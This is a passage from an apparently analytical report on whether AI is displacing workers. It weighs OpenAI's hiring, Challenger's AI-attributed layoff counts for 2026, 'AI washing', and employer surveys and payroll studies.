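| The employer expects AI to do it | Falls, or quality suffers, until AI takes over | Depends on how well the AI performs | Likely if the AI disappoints |
| The money goes to computing | Falls in the teams that lose people | AI specialists and data center staff | Possible once money is available again |
| AI is only the stated reason | Follows sales, or holds up if the company had too many staff | Resumes when business improves | Likely when business improves |

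AI has displaced workers only if it now does the work they used to do. The best evidence would be a record of the work itself, such as an insurer's log of software settling the claims that departed clerks used to settle. Stable output alone is not enough, because an overstaffed company could let people go without losing output even if it had no AI.

Anticipatory layoffs are plausible because many executives expect more from AI than they have yet seen. Graham, who directs a survey of finance chiefs, told Fortune (2026) in March that the productivity gains executives see are more wished for than realised. If the gains do not arrive, a company that cut staff in anticipation has to hire again. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, reports such reversals at Klarna and Ford, but notes that nobody knows how common they are, since companies do not always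 publicise them. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicted that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. If that happens, a search for only the old titles will miss much of the rehiring.

When a company lays off staff to spend more on computing, AI causes the layoffs without doing any of the work. Chapman (2026), in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*, describes this at several companies, including Meta, which cut about 8,000 jobs while spending heavily on AI infrastructure. It is therefore wrong to say that AI has nothing to do with such cuts, or for executives to imply that software has taken over the jobs. The cuts may even help OpenAI hire, if companies spend some of the savings on its services.

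The motives can overlap. *为AI投资腾资金？* ("Freeing up money for AI investment?"; 叶, 2026) relays a Financial Times analysis in which Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at the bank RBC, said technology companies were both correcting earlier overhiring and freeing capital for AI. Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, thought executives would rather credit AI with efficiency gains than admit they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Gartner also judged that wider economic conditions had influenced most recent cuts more than automation had.

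Financial results are another check, though a weak one. In a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 80 percent reported workforce reductions, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns (Angelo, 2026). If AI were already doing the departed workers' jobs cheaply at most of these companies, their returns should have improved, though the cost of installing AI could hide the savings for a year or two.

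### How much OpenAI's hiring proves

Under Bayes' rule, how far evidence should change someone's mind about a claim depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. OpenAI's hiring would be strong evidence against widespread displacement only if the company would probably not hire like this while AI was displacing many workers.

There is little reason to think so. If AI were replacing workers widely, its makers would have eager customers and plenty of money, and would want people to build, sell and install their products. Suppose, purely for illustration, that hiring on this scale is 90 percent likely if AI is displacing workers widely and 95 percent likely if it is not. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally probable would then calculate:

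P(not displacing widely | hiring) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The news raises this person's estimate from 50 percent to about 51 percent. If Anthropic's growth were an independent observation with the same probabilities, it would add little more than another percentage point. It should add less than that, because the two companies are growing for much the same reasons.

These probabilities are invented, and a sceptic could reasonably choose others. If OpenAI had only a 50 percent chance of hiring like this in a world of widespread displacement, the result would be 66 percent. To reach 90 percent, the sceptic would have to lower that chance to about 11 percent and so believe that a company with such valuable AI would almost never need thousands more people. Someone could also argue that widespread displacement makes OpenAI's hiring more likely because it increases the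 company's sales. The hiring news would then be slight evidence for displacement.

The best reply is to look at which jobs OpenAI is filling. Hiring for roles that its own tools are sold to automate would be stronger evidence against widespread displacement than hiring salespeople or researchers. Suppose OpenAI sold an agent as a replacement for customer support staff, then hired hundreds of support staff itself. If that hiring were 30 percent likely if displacement were widespread and 80 percent likely otherwise (again, invented numbers), the same calculation would give a 73 percent chance that displacement is not widespread.

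This reply is partly persuasive, because the March plan included engineers and OpenAI sells Codex to do part of their work. But no breakdown of the plan by job is available, and growth complicates the comparison. If support requests tripled while support staff grew by half, each employee would handle twice as many requests, possibly because of AI. Staffing relative to workload would therefore be more informative than staffing alone.

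The closest available evidence comes from Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), who found in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* that American firms that spent heavily on AI later increased their headcount by about 10 percent, including in engineering, sales and customer service. This is better evidence than OpenAI's plan because it covers many businesses that buy AI and the kinds of work AI is supposed to take over. But like the French robot buyers, these firms may have grown partly by taking business from competitors.

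## Layoff announcements that name AI

Futurism and others contrasted OpenAI's hiring with layoffs attributed to AI. Most US figures for those layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a private outplacement firm in Chicago that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm has published totals of announced job cuts going back to 1989 and has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

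### How Challenger counts job cuts

Challenger gathers employers' layoff announcements and sorts them by industry, place and reason. It also draws on mass-layoff data collected by state labour departments, according to a short guide to the monthly figures from the exchange operator CME Group (2026). Each cut gets only one reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists 25 reasons, from AI to avian flu, and the jobs listed under them add up exactly to the year-to-date total of 477,033. If a company blames weak sales, surplus managers and AI, Challenger has to pick one reason for the whole cut.

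Two cases from July show how Challenger decides which cause to record for a layoff. Visa announced a 7 percent job cut as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger filed those jobs under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses who reviewed whether treatment was necessary, after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said that Montefiore was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which Datavant product it was using, so Challenger filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

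Montefiore is a much stronger candidate for displacement than Visa, because a specific piece of software may have taken over a specific job there. Visa offered only a general expectation. Challenger's method ranks them in the opposite order because it classifies layoffs by what employers say, and Visa named AI.

An announced cut also does not always mean that someone loses a job. Employers may be eliminating vacant positions, they may spread the cuts over many months, and some cuts never happen because circumstances change, as CME Group notes. When an employer announces a reduction over several years, Challenger records the full announced figure immediately. Challenger sometimes writes in its reports that AI "has been cited in 112,713 job cut announcements", but the figure is the number of jobs, not the number of announcements.

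The count covers only a small part of all layoffs, because most are too small or routine to be announced. American employers lay off or discharge more than a million people in a typical month, according to official statistics, while Challenger found fewer than 700,000 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026.

### The figures for 2026

AI was the most common reason for announced cuts in every month from March to July. It was then almost absent from the count until November. The table combines months where the published totals allow only a combined figure.

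| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, February and April | 240,129 | 33,794 | 14% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

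Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) relays the November figures for AI from the report that Challenger released on 3 December. AI-attributed cuts had risen 160 percent from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that total announced cuts fell 41 percent over the same period, from 1,170,821.

The total fell mostly because the federal government did not repeat the huge cuts it made in early 2025, and AI had little to do with the fall. Government cuts fell 92 percent, to 23,794, which implies roughly 300,000 the year before. That drop accounts for more than half of the overall decline. Excluding government, announced cuts fell by about 23 percent, and AI's share of those cuts rose from about 6 percent to 21 percent, so the unusual 2025 total does not fully explain the growth in AI's share.

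A few large employers can greatly change the monthly number of job cuts attributed to AI. Employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI in October 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years*, but only 142 in December, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report*. AI's ability to do people's work did not fall comparably in those two months. May 2026 accounted for 27 percent of the AI-attributed cuts in the first eleven months of that year. A single month's figure is therefore almost no guide to how fast AI is spreading through workplaces, and the low figure for October 2026 and the jump in November got more attention than they deserved.

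One company may account for most of November's jump. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods maker, said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Blumenfeld does not say how many jobs Challenger recorded for the company. But consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012, and cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those cuts were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger attributed them to AI, one plan with four years to run would make up well over half of the month's AI-attributed cuts.

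### Relabelling

Some of the growth since 2025 probably comes from employers naming AI more readily. In 2025 Challenger filed 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", the category it uses when a company blames new technology and only alludes to AI. In the first seven months of 2026 that category held 12 jobs, all of them at Montefiore. Adding it to the AI category gives 75,055 cuts for the whole of 2025, so the 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026 is an increase of about 90 percent, rather than 160 percent.

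Layoffs in the technology industry are another reason for suspicion. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in August that AI-related cutting had been limited outside that industry. Between January and October, AI-attributed cuts were about 73,000 higher than a year earlier, but technology companies' cuts for all reasons were only about 30,000 higher. Even if AI caused every additional technology layoff, most of the growth in AI-attributed cuts would have to come from other industries, where such cuts were few, or from technology layoffs that employers would once have explained differently.

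The new explanation could still be true. Technology companies might have finished correcting their pandemic hiring by 2026, with those layoffs ending just as AI began to cause others. The total would then hardly change even though the causes did. The arithmetic rules out only the simplest reading, that 73,000 additional cuts attributed to AI mean 73,000 additional layoffs.

### OpenAI's plan beside the cuts

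OpenAI planned to add 3,500 people, about 2.5 percent of the number of job cuts attributed to AI from January to November. Its hiring could not have made much difference to the number of jobs available to people whose employers blamed AI for their layoffs, whatever it implies about OpenAI's own technology.

The comparison is rough. OpenAI's figure is net growth, whereas Challenger counts cuts without subtracting the same companies' hiring. OpenAI's plan covered staff worldwide over about nine months, while Challenger's figure covers eleven months of announcements by employers in the United States, some of which run to 2030. Both figures also reflect plans. The people differ too, since a claims clerk dismissed in Illinois is unlikely to become a researcher in San Francisco.

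Challenger's count of hiring plans is a fairer comparison for its count of cuts. Employers announced plans to hire 678,188 people through November, according to Human Resources Director, but about 487,400 of those jobs were seasonal. That leaves about 191,000 other jobs, somewhat more than the AI-attributed cuts and far fewer than the cuts for all reasons. The balance was much worse in technology, where employers had announced 17,231 hires and 149,023 cuts by July. The hiring figures are less complete than those for cuts because companies seldom issue press releases when they fill ordinary vacancies.

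### What individual companies said

In February 2026, Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that the business was strong and that smaller teams using AI tools could do more and do it better. This is a claim of displacement, because it concerns what AI can do now. But Block's workforce had more than doubled since 2019, and Dorsey acknowledged that the company had overhired during the pandemic. So even if Block runs smoothly with far fewer people, the reason could be that it was overstaffed before the cuts.

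The following month, Atlassian, an Australian maker of software for office teams, cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its staff. It said it wanted the money for AI development and for selling to large companies. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, added that AI was also changing the skills and the number of people the company needed, but his explanation was mainly about the budget, whereas Dorsey had mainly described work that AI could already take on. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* ("AI layoffs surge sixteenfold in November as a wave of restructuring reaches non-technology companies"; 2026) nevertheless lists Atlassian with Block and the social media company Snap as companies that had announced large layoffs because of AI.

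Companies commonly gave budget explanations for layoffs well before 2026. Autodesk, which makes design software, cut 1,350 jobs in 2025, about 9 percent of its workforce, partly to "accelerate investments" in AI, according to Fortune (2025). Workday, another software company, mentioned the growth that demand for AI could bring in its layoff notice. Neither statement means that AI could do the laid-off employees' work. Meta's 8,000 job cuts, made while it was spending heavily on data centers, belong in the same category.

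Oracle, the business software company, tied 21,000 job cuts in 2026 to increased investment in AI, The Irish Times (2026) reports. A former employee, whom the newspaper calls Lindsay, disputes that explanation, saying that managers had pressured staff to use AI and that "they were using us to train something" that would ultimately replace them. Lindsay's account implies that Oracle expected the software to do the team's work. AI would have displaced nobody on the team if the cuts only paid for computing. Oracle did not respond to the newspaper, and Lindsay was in a legal dispute with the company, so there is little basis for choosing between the two accounts, which could both be true of different teams.

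Amazon gave two explanations for the same cut. In October 2025 it announced that it would eliminate about 14,000 office jobs. In the announcement, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and argued for a leaner organisation. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the reason was culture and excess layers of management, not AI or cost-cutting, according to Entrepreneur. Amazon announced another 16,000 job cuts in January 2026.

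Someone could reasonably classify the cut as AI-attributed from the first message, but not from the second. The choice makes a large difference to the statistics, because 14,000 jobs is equivalent to 45 percent of all the cuts Challenger attributed to AI that October. Jassy had told employees in June 2025 that AI would probably shrink Amazon's office workforce over the next few years. That forecast is consistent with his later denial if the autumn cuts came before the effect he expected.

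Procter & Gamble and Allstate, the Illinois insurer, made the announcements that drew the most attention in November, because neither is a technology company. Both named AI as one of several reasons. Andy Challenger said that such companies were tying AI and automation "to long-term plans for how the work gets done". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the industry's highest monthly total on record, above the 5,459 announced in November 2008 during the financial crisis.

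Procter & Gamble's timetable runs to 2030, which shows that most of its planned job reductions anticipate automation that is not yet doing the work. The plan also concerns factories and supply chains, where automation includes a lot of machinery unrelated to the language models that OpenAI sells. With four years to act, the company may not have to dismiss many people, since it can leave posts empty as people retire or resign. Allstate's case is closer to the argument about OpenAI, because insurers employ many people to read documents and answer questions, which current AI does well. But naming AI as a factor in a reduction does not identify which jobs it took over.

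### AI washing and the motives for naming AI

Altman said that AI washing occurs alongside real displacement in February 2026, while attending an AI summit in India, a month before the Financial Times report. He said he did not know the exact percentage of layoffs that were AI washing. He also has an interest in both parts of the remark, because fear of mass unemployment makes regulation of OpenAI more likely, while the belief that its products can do people's jobs helps to sell them. The remark is better read as an informed opinion that both happen than as evidence of how often.

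Investors are the most obvious audience for AI washing. A company that attributes job cuts to its mastery of AI rather than to poor sales looks efficient instead of weak. Block's share price rose sharply after Dorsey's announcement. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) in January that companies whose layoffs are attributed to AI in headlines say only "We expect that AI will cover this work." Cappelli thought that they were only hoping, and said it because they believed investors wanted to hear it. By that account, many announcements are forecasts rather than lies, and journalists and statisticians have reported them as things that have already happened.

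Critics also point to how few cuts were blamed on tariffs. Employers blamed AI for more than 54,000 cuts in 2025 and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, a gap that economists found hard to believe, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of 'AI-washing' job cuts*. Import taxes had risen steeply that year, while the AI tools were new. Companies may have wanted to avoid criticising the government's trade policy. But nothing shows that they blamed AI for cuts caused by tariffs. A company hurt by tariffs can truthfully blame economic conditions, and Challenger listed 253,206 cuts under that heading in 2025.

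Employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Andy Challenger said in the July report that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". He thought this explained why companies had swung from hedging to citing AI aggressively, and he expected them to become more careful again as regulation takes shape. Montefiore had reason to be cautious because its new contract with the nurses would oblige it to meet union leaders if it replaced people with AI.

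How these motives balance depends on the company. A listed technology firm that sells AI products gains a lot from claiming that AI runs its own offices, while a hospital gains almost nothing and risks a dispute with its staff and the distrust of its patients. Up to July 2026, Challenger had attributed only one health care cut to AI, the loss of 39 jobs at a Californian telehealth provider. Some of the difference between industries must reflect how useful AI is to each, but some surely reflects how much companies benefit from naming AI as the cause. The figures for technology are therefore more likely to be too high, and those for health care too low.

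### New York's checkbox and Klarna's reversal

New York State requires companies planning a large layoff there to file a notice, and since March 2025 the form has included a question about whether technological innovation or automation contributed. Employers that answer yes must name the technology, such as AI. In nearly a year after the question was added, about 160 companies filed notices and none answered yes. They included Amazon, which had discussed AI at length in its message about its October layoffs.

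An executive can exaggerate the role of AI in a press release without consequence, but lawyers, unions and legislators can use what a company states on an official form. If executives believed that AI was already doing the departing employees' work, at least a few should have ticked the box. The lack of ticked boxes is evidence against the boldest announcements, but it does not establish that AI caused none of the layoffs. A cautious lawyer would advise leaving the box empty whenever another reason was available, and a company cutting jobs to pay for data centers could honestly leave it empty. The form also doesn't cover layoffs too small to require a notice.

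A company can control what it writes on a form more easily than what it does later, and Klarna is the best-known example. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

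Klarna kept the assistant, which went on handling most of the chats, and recruited a modest number of people for flexible remote work. Sceptics often say that the company replaced its staff with AI and had to take them back, which is only partly right. Its total headcount had fallen from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, and it did not return to the earlier level. The reversal shows that Klarna overestimated how much of the work AI could do well. But AI still took over a good deal of the work, which is evidence against the claim that no displacement is happening at all.

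### Displacement without an announcement

Klarna reduced its workforce in those years mainly by not replacing people who left. A company can lose two thousand positions that way without announcing a layoff, so a count of announcements would miss them. Most of the jobs lost in the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* also came from reduced hiring. Leaving vacancies unfilled costs less than paying severance and attracts less attention. If employers respond to AI mainly in this way, Challenger's figure could be far too low, even though many of the announcements it includes are exaggerated.

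Counts of AI layoffs can also miss outsourced work. Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to answer its customers' calls, then gives the calls to an AI agent and ends the contract. The firm lays off 300 people and truthfully explains that it lost a client. Challenger would file those jobs under loss of contract, a category that held 40,758 cuts by July 2026. Most of those cuts probably have nothing to do with AI, but the employers' stated reasons don't identify the ones that do. If the firm's staff work in Manila, an American count won't include them. Freelance translators and illustrators who lose work to AI are also missing, because they have no employer to announce a layoff.

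AI washing inflates the count with layoffs that AI did not cause, while unfilled vacancies, lost contracts and employers reluctant to name AI keep real displacement out of it. These errors do not cancel out in any predictable way, so the 142,393 figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of American jobs that AI displaced in those eleven months. Adjusting the announcements cannot make it one, because the missing cases never produced an announcement.

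## Surveys of employers

Surveys can reach employers that never announce a job cut. They also give companies less reason for AI washing, because the organisers publish only totals, so investors cannot reward a company for its answer. In the largest surveys by central banks and the US Census Bureau, most employers report that AI has not changed how many people they employ.

### The New York Fed's regional surveys

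The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys service firms and manufacturers in its region every month and adds special questions four or five times a year, according to its *Regional Business Surveys*. In August 2025 it asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they had used AI in the previous six months, and how they had changed their workforce because of it. A firm that used AI only to search for information did not count as a user.

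The New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reports that 1 percent of service firms using AI had laid people off because of it, 12 percent had hired fewer people and 11 percent had hired more. No manufacturer reported AI-related layoffs. The bank surveyed firms again in August 2026 and published the results in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

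| Change because of AI | Service firms using AI, 2025 | Service firms using AI, 2026 | All service firms, 2025 | All service firms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid people off | 1% | 4% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Hired fewer | 12% | 15% | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| Hired more | 11% | 13% | 4.4% | 7.9% |

The share of service firms using AI rose from 40 to 61 percent. The last two columns account for this rise, assuming that firms without AI made none of these changes.

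On this calculation, the share of all service firms reporting AI-related layoffs shows no trend over the three years. It was 2.5 percent in 2024, when a quarter of service firms used AI and 10 percent of those users reported such layoffs. It then fell to 0.4 percent, and a year later rose sixfold to 2.4 percent. In a regional survey, a few firms' answers may be enough to cause swings of this size.

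In 2026, AI led nearly four times as many service firms to reduce hiring as to lay people off. About as many firms increased hiring as reduced it, but the effects on the number of jobs may not cancel out, because a firm that recruited one AI specialist counts as much as a firm that left 50 posts empty.

Layoffs may also be rare because most firms still use AI lightly and have hardly tested how much of their work it could do. In 2026, three-quarters of service firms described their investment in AI as minimal to modest. At the median service firm using AI, only 17 percent of workers used it.

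### Executives in four countries

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked each executive how AI had affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. The five possible answers ranged from an increase of more than 5 percent to a decrease of more than 5 percent.

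More than 90 percent of employers reported that AI had no effect on employment. The share was 95 percent in Germany, 89 percent in both the United States and Britain, and 81 percent in Australia. Yotzov and colleagues estimated the average effect by counting each small change as 2.5 percent and each large one as 7.5 percent. They estimated that AI had lowered employment by 0.09 percent in the United States and 0.14 percent in Britain, and had raised it by 0.07 percent in Germany and 0.32 percent in Australia.

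These effects are close to zero as percentages, but 0.09 percent of the roughly 135 million private-sector employees in the United States is about 120,000 jobs. That is the same order of magnitude as the job cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in 2026. The estimate is imprecise because the executives' answers were coarse, and it is a net figure over three years.

The survey has some advantages over commercial polls. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors, as many as 80 percent of respondents by one estimate. Members of the American and British panels are not paid, and the organisers recruit them by telephone to confirm who they are. For ten years, the panels' answers about sales and employment have also closely tracked official statistics.

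According to Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and the workforce, a revised version of the paper later in the year found that 78 percent of firms used AI, up from 69 percent in the earlier version. The net effect on employment over the previous three years was still close to zero.

### The Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is much larger and covers employers of every size outside farming. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered the AI questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. The response rate was only about 10 percent, so the results could be wrong if businesses that answered differ from those that did not.

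The Bureau asked businesses whether using AI had changed how many people they employed over the previous six months. Of the businesses using AI, 2.3 percent said it had increased employment, 2.0 percent said it had decreased employment, and 95.7 percent reported no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8, 2.6 and 94.6 percent. AI use had spread a great deal since then, but the businesses using it had not become more likely to report a change in employment.

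Ten percent of businesses using AI told the Bureau that it performed a task an employee used to do, about five times the share that reported lower employment. Most businesses that hand tasks to AI therefore seem to keep the people who used to do them, at least for the first six months. But among businesses where AI had taken over tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of them rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years.

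According to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), businesses that used AI in more functions, such as marketing and IT, and invested more in it were also more likely to report a decrease in employment. This is a correlation, and a company that was already reorganising may have both cut staff and invested in AI. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the effect will stay as small when businesses that now use AI lightly come to use it heavily.

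The Census Bureau and the central banks give very different estimates of how many firms use AI. In late 2025, the Census survey put the share at 18 percent, and the American part of the executive survey put it at 78 percent (Federal Reserve 2026). The Census figure counts every firm equally, while the executive survey figure weights firms by number of employees. Weighting the Census figure by employees raises it only to 32 percent, so most of the gap must come from other differences, such as how the questions are worded and who answers them.

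### Shares of firms and shares of jobs

AI was the stated reason for 21 percent of the job cuts that Challenger counted from January to November 2026 (142,393 of 692,510). In surveys by the Census Bureau and the New York Fed, only 2 to 4 percent of firms using AI said they had reduced staff because of it. These figures can all be accurate, because Challenger's is a share of job cuts and the others are shares of firms.

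Suppose an economy has 100 firms. One cuts 1,000 jobs because of AI, nine cut a total of 3,000 because of weak sales, and the rest cut none. AI is then the reason for 25 percent of the jobs cut, although managers at 99 of the 100 firms can truthfully say that it led to no layoffs at their firms. If 12 of the other firms each hire 20 fewer people because of AI, 240 fewer people are hired, but neither figure changes.

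Layoff announcements come disproportionately from large employers, because a small firm that lets three people go has no reason to issue a press release. Large employers are also more likely to be cutting jobs somewhere at any given time. Angelo reports that many of the large companies in Gartner's survey had reduced their workforces regardless of AI adoption.

Large firms do not appear much more likely than small ones to report an AI effect, since Tabarrok found essentially the same Census results after weighting firms by employment. The weighted figures still do not measure how many jobs were lost, because an employer of 10,000 people has the same weight whether it cut ten jobs or 3,000. A few very large cuts could therefore make up most of the announced job losses even if only 2 percent of large firms cut any jobs.

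Only 1 percent of laid-off workers in a Gallup survey cited AI or automation as the reason, according to Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. Challenger's 21 percent is a share of announced cuts, which are only a small part of all layoffs. Even if all 142,393 AI-attributed cuts had already happened, they would make up at most about 1.3 percent of the more than 11 million layoffs and discharges from January to November. As shares of all layoffs, the two figures agree quite well, although laid-off workers may not know why their employer chose them.

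The Federal Reserve's regular report on business conditions draws on conversations with local businesses and covers 12 districts, each with millions of workers. In October 2026 it described AI as starting to eliminate jobs in five of them, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs*. This is evidence that displacement had begun in several parts of the country, but it doesn't show how many jobs were involved.

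### Layoffs in anticipation of AI

A survey of executives by Davenport and Srinivasan gives a very different impression from the central banks' surveys. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reported that companies were reducing headcount because of what AI might soon be able to do. Of the executives surveyed, 39 percent said their organisations had made low-to-moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, and 21 percent said they had made large ones. Another 29 percent were hiring fewer people, according to *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article that quotes the results.

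If 60 percent of all companies had made layoffs in anticipation of AI, it would be hard to explain why 89 percent of American and British executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment at their firms. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference. A manager who dismissed people because of what AI might do next year could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that the *use* of AI had not affected employment. But Yotzov and colleagues asked about AI's impact in general, so many managers would presumably have counted such layoffs.

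Executives at large organisations can easily connect a staff reduction with their plans for AI, because some team there is nearly always shrinking. "Low-to-moderate" could also mean anything from a few jobs to a substantial part of the workforce.

The Harvard Business Review survey is therefore good evidence that executives make anticipatory layoffs and admit it, but a poor guide to how common such layoffs are among employers in general. According to the central banks' survey, only about one American firm in ten had changed its employment in either direction because of AI by late 2025, and the share with anticipatory layoffs was presumably smaller. These layoffs could still be a large part of the cuts that employers blame on AI, since so few firms report any effect from using it.

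Employers can also slow hiring in anticipation of AI's effects. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* cites a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which two-thirds of chief executives said they were freezing hiring because of uncertainty about the economy and AI. Because that answer combines two reasons, it doesn't show how many would have kept hiring if AI had been their only worry.

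### Forecasts of future cuts

Employers expect AI to have a much larger effect in future than it has had so far. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected it to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. In Britain the expected reduction grew from 0.8 percent in early 2025 to 1.4 percent around the end of the year. British firms that predicted a reduction expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people, so if they are right, most of it will not involve layoffs.

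For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked American executives in March how AI would affect demand for workers over the next 12 months. The executives expected AI to reduce demand by 0.8 percent for workers with college degrees and by 1.1 percent for those without. The researchers think such forecasts are too pessimistic about total employment, because the forecasts leave out jobs at companies that do not exist yet and the extra demand created by higher productivity.

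The answers also depend heavily on the question. In a KPMG survey of chief executives at large American companies, 9 percent planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments and 55 percent expected AI to increase their hiring, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). But 99 percent of chief executives told the consultancy Mercer that AI and automation would reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. A company that planned to replace some clerks with software but hire a larger number of engineers could answer yes to Mercer's question and still tell KPMG that AI would increase its hiring.

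Past forecasts of AI layoffs have been too high. In August 2025, 13 percent of service firms in the New York Fed's survey expected to lay people off because of AI within six months. A similar share had expected this in 2024, but only 1 percent of the firms using AI reported such layoffs in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because each forecast covered August to February, while the next survey covered February to August. But the forecasts could have been right only if firms made nearly all their AI layoffs in the months the later surveys did not cover.

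### What managers may not know

The executives in the American and British panels forecast their firms' employment quite accurately. But to estimate AI's effect, they have to guess how many people they would have employed without it. A manager who did not replace two salespeople who left may put this down to a weak market, even if the team needed AI to manage without them. Another manager may credit AI with savings that came from losing a customer.

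The executives' own experience of AI may not help their forecasts much, since they used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Yotzov and colleagues put the same question to employees of American firms, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years, whereas American executives expected a fall of 1.2 percent. Executives know more about hiring plans, but employees may know more about what the software can do, so it is not obvious which group to believe.

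Firms can also end up employing fewer people than expected without anyone deciding to cut jobs. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), which used wage records instead of managers' opinions, found that by late 2025, Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11 percent further behind their previous employment path than non-adopters, mostly because they hired less. A manager at such a firm might have seen only vacancies that did not seem urgent to fill, and could honestly have told a survey that AI had made no difference.

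## Payroll and job-posting data

Payroll records, job advertisements and population surveys let researchers look for displacement without asking managers what caused it. Economists can see how many people hold each kind of job, and often their ages, and compare occupations that AI could affect with those it could not. By mid-2026, they had found no broad loss of American jobs this way, but they had found a growing shortfall of jobs for people in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of that shortfall AI caused.

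### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers choose a group of jobs that AI could affect and a comparison group that it could not, then subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group. For example, they might take the change in the number of young call-centre agents since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and subtract the change in the number of young care workers over the same period.

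| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agents (exposed) | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Care workers (comparison) | 1,000 | 1,050 | +50 |

Difference-in-differences = (900 − 1,000) − (1,050 − 1,000) = −150

The comparison puts the loss at 150 agents. That includes the 100 that a simple before-and-after count would show and another 50 that the growth in care work suggests the region would have gained without AI.

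That is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. If call centres were already moving abroad, and agents had lost 40 jobs relative to care workers in each earlier period of the same length, AI would explain only about 110 of the 150. Researchers can partly test the assumption by checking whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before AI arrived. They can also check whether experienced workers were affected, because offshoring should eliminate older agents' jobs too. A gap that appears only among the young probably has another cause.

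The method can also exaggerate the total loss, because the gap between two groups is not a count of jobs that disappeared. If neither occupation would have grown without AI, and the 50 additional care workers would otherwise have been agents, the region has only 50 fewer jobs overall, but the calculation still gives 150.

### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by their exposure to large language models and divides them into five groups.

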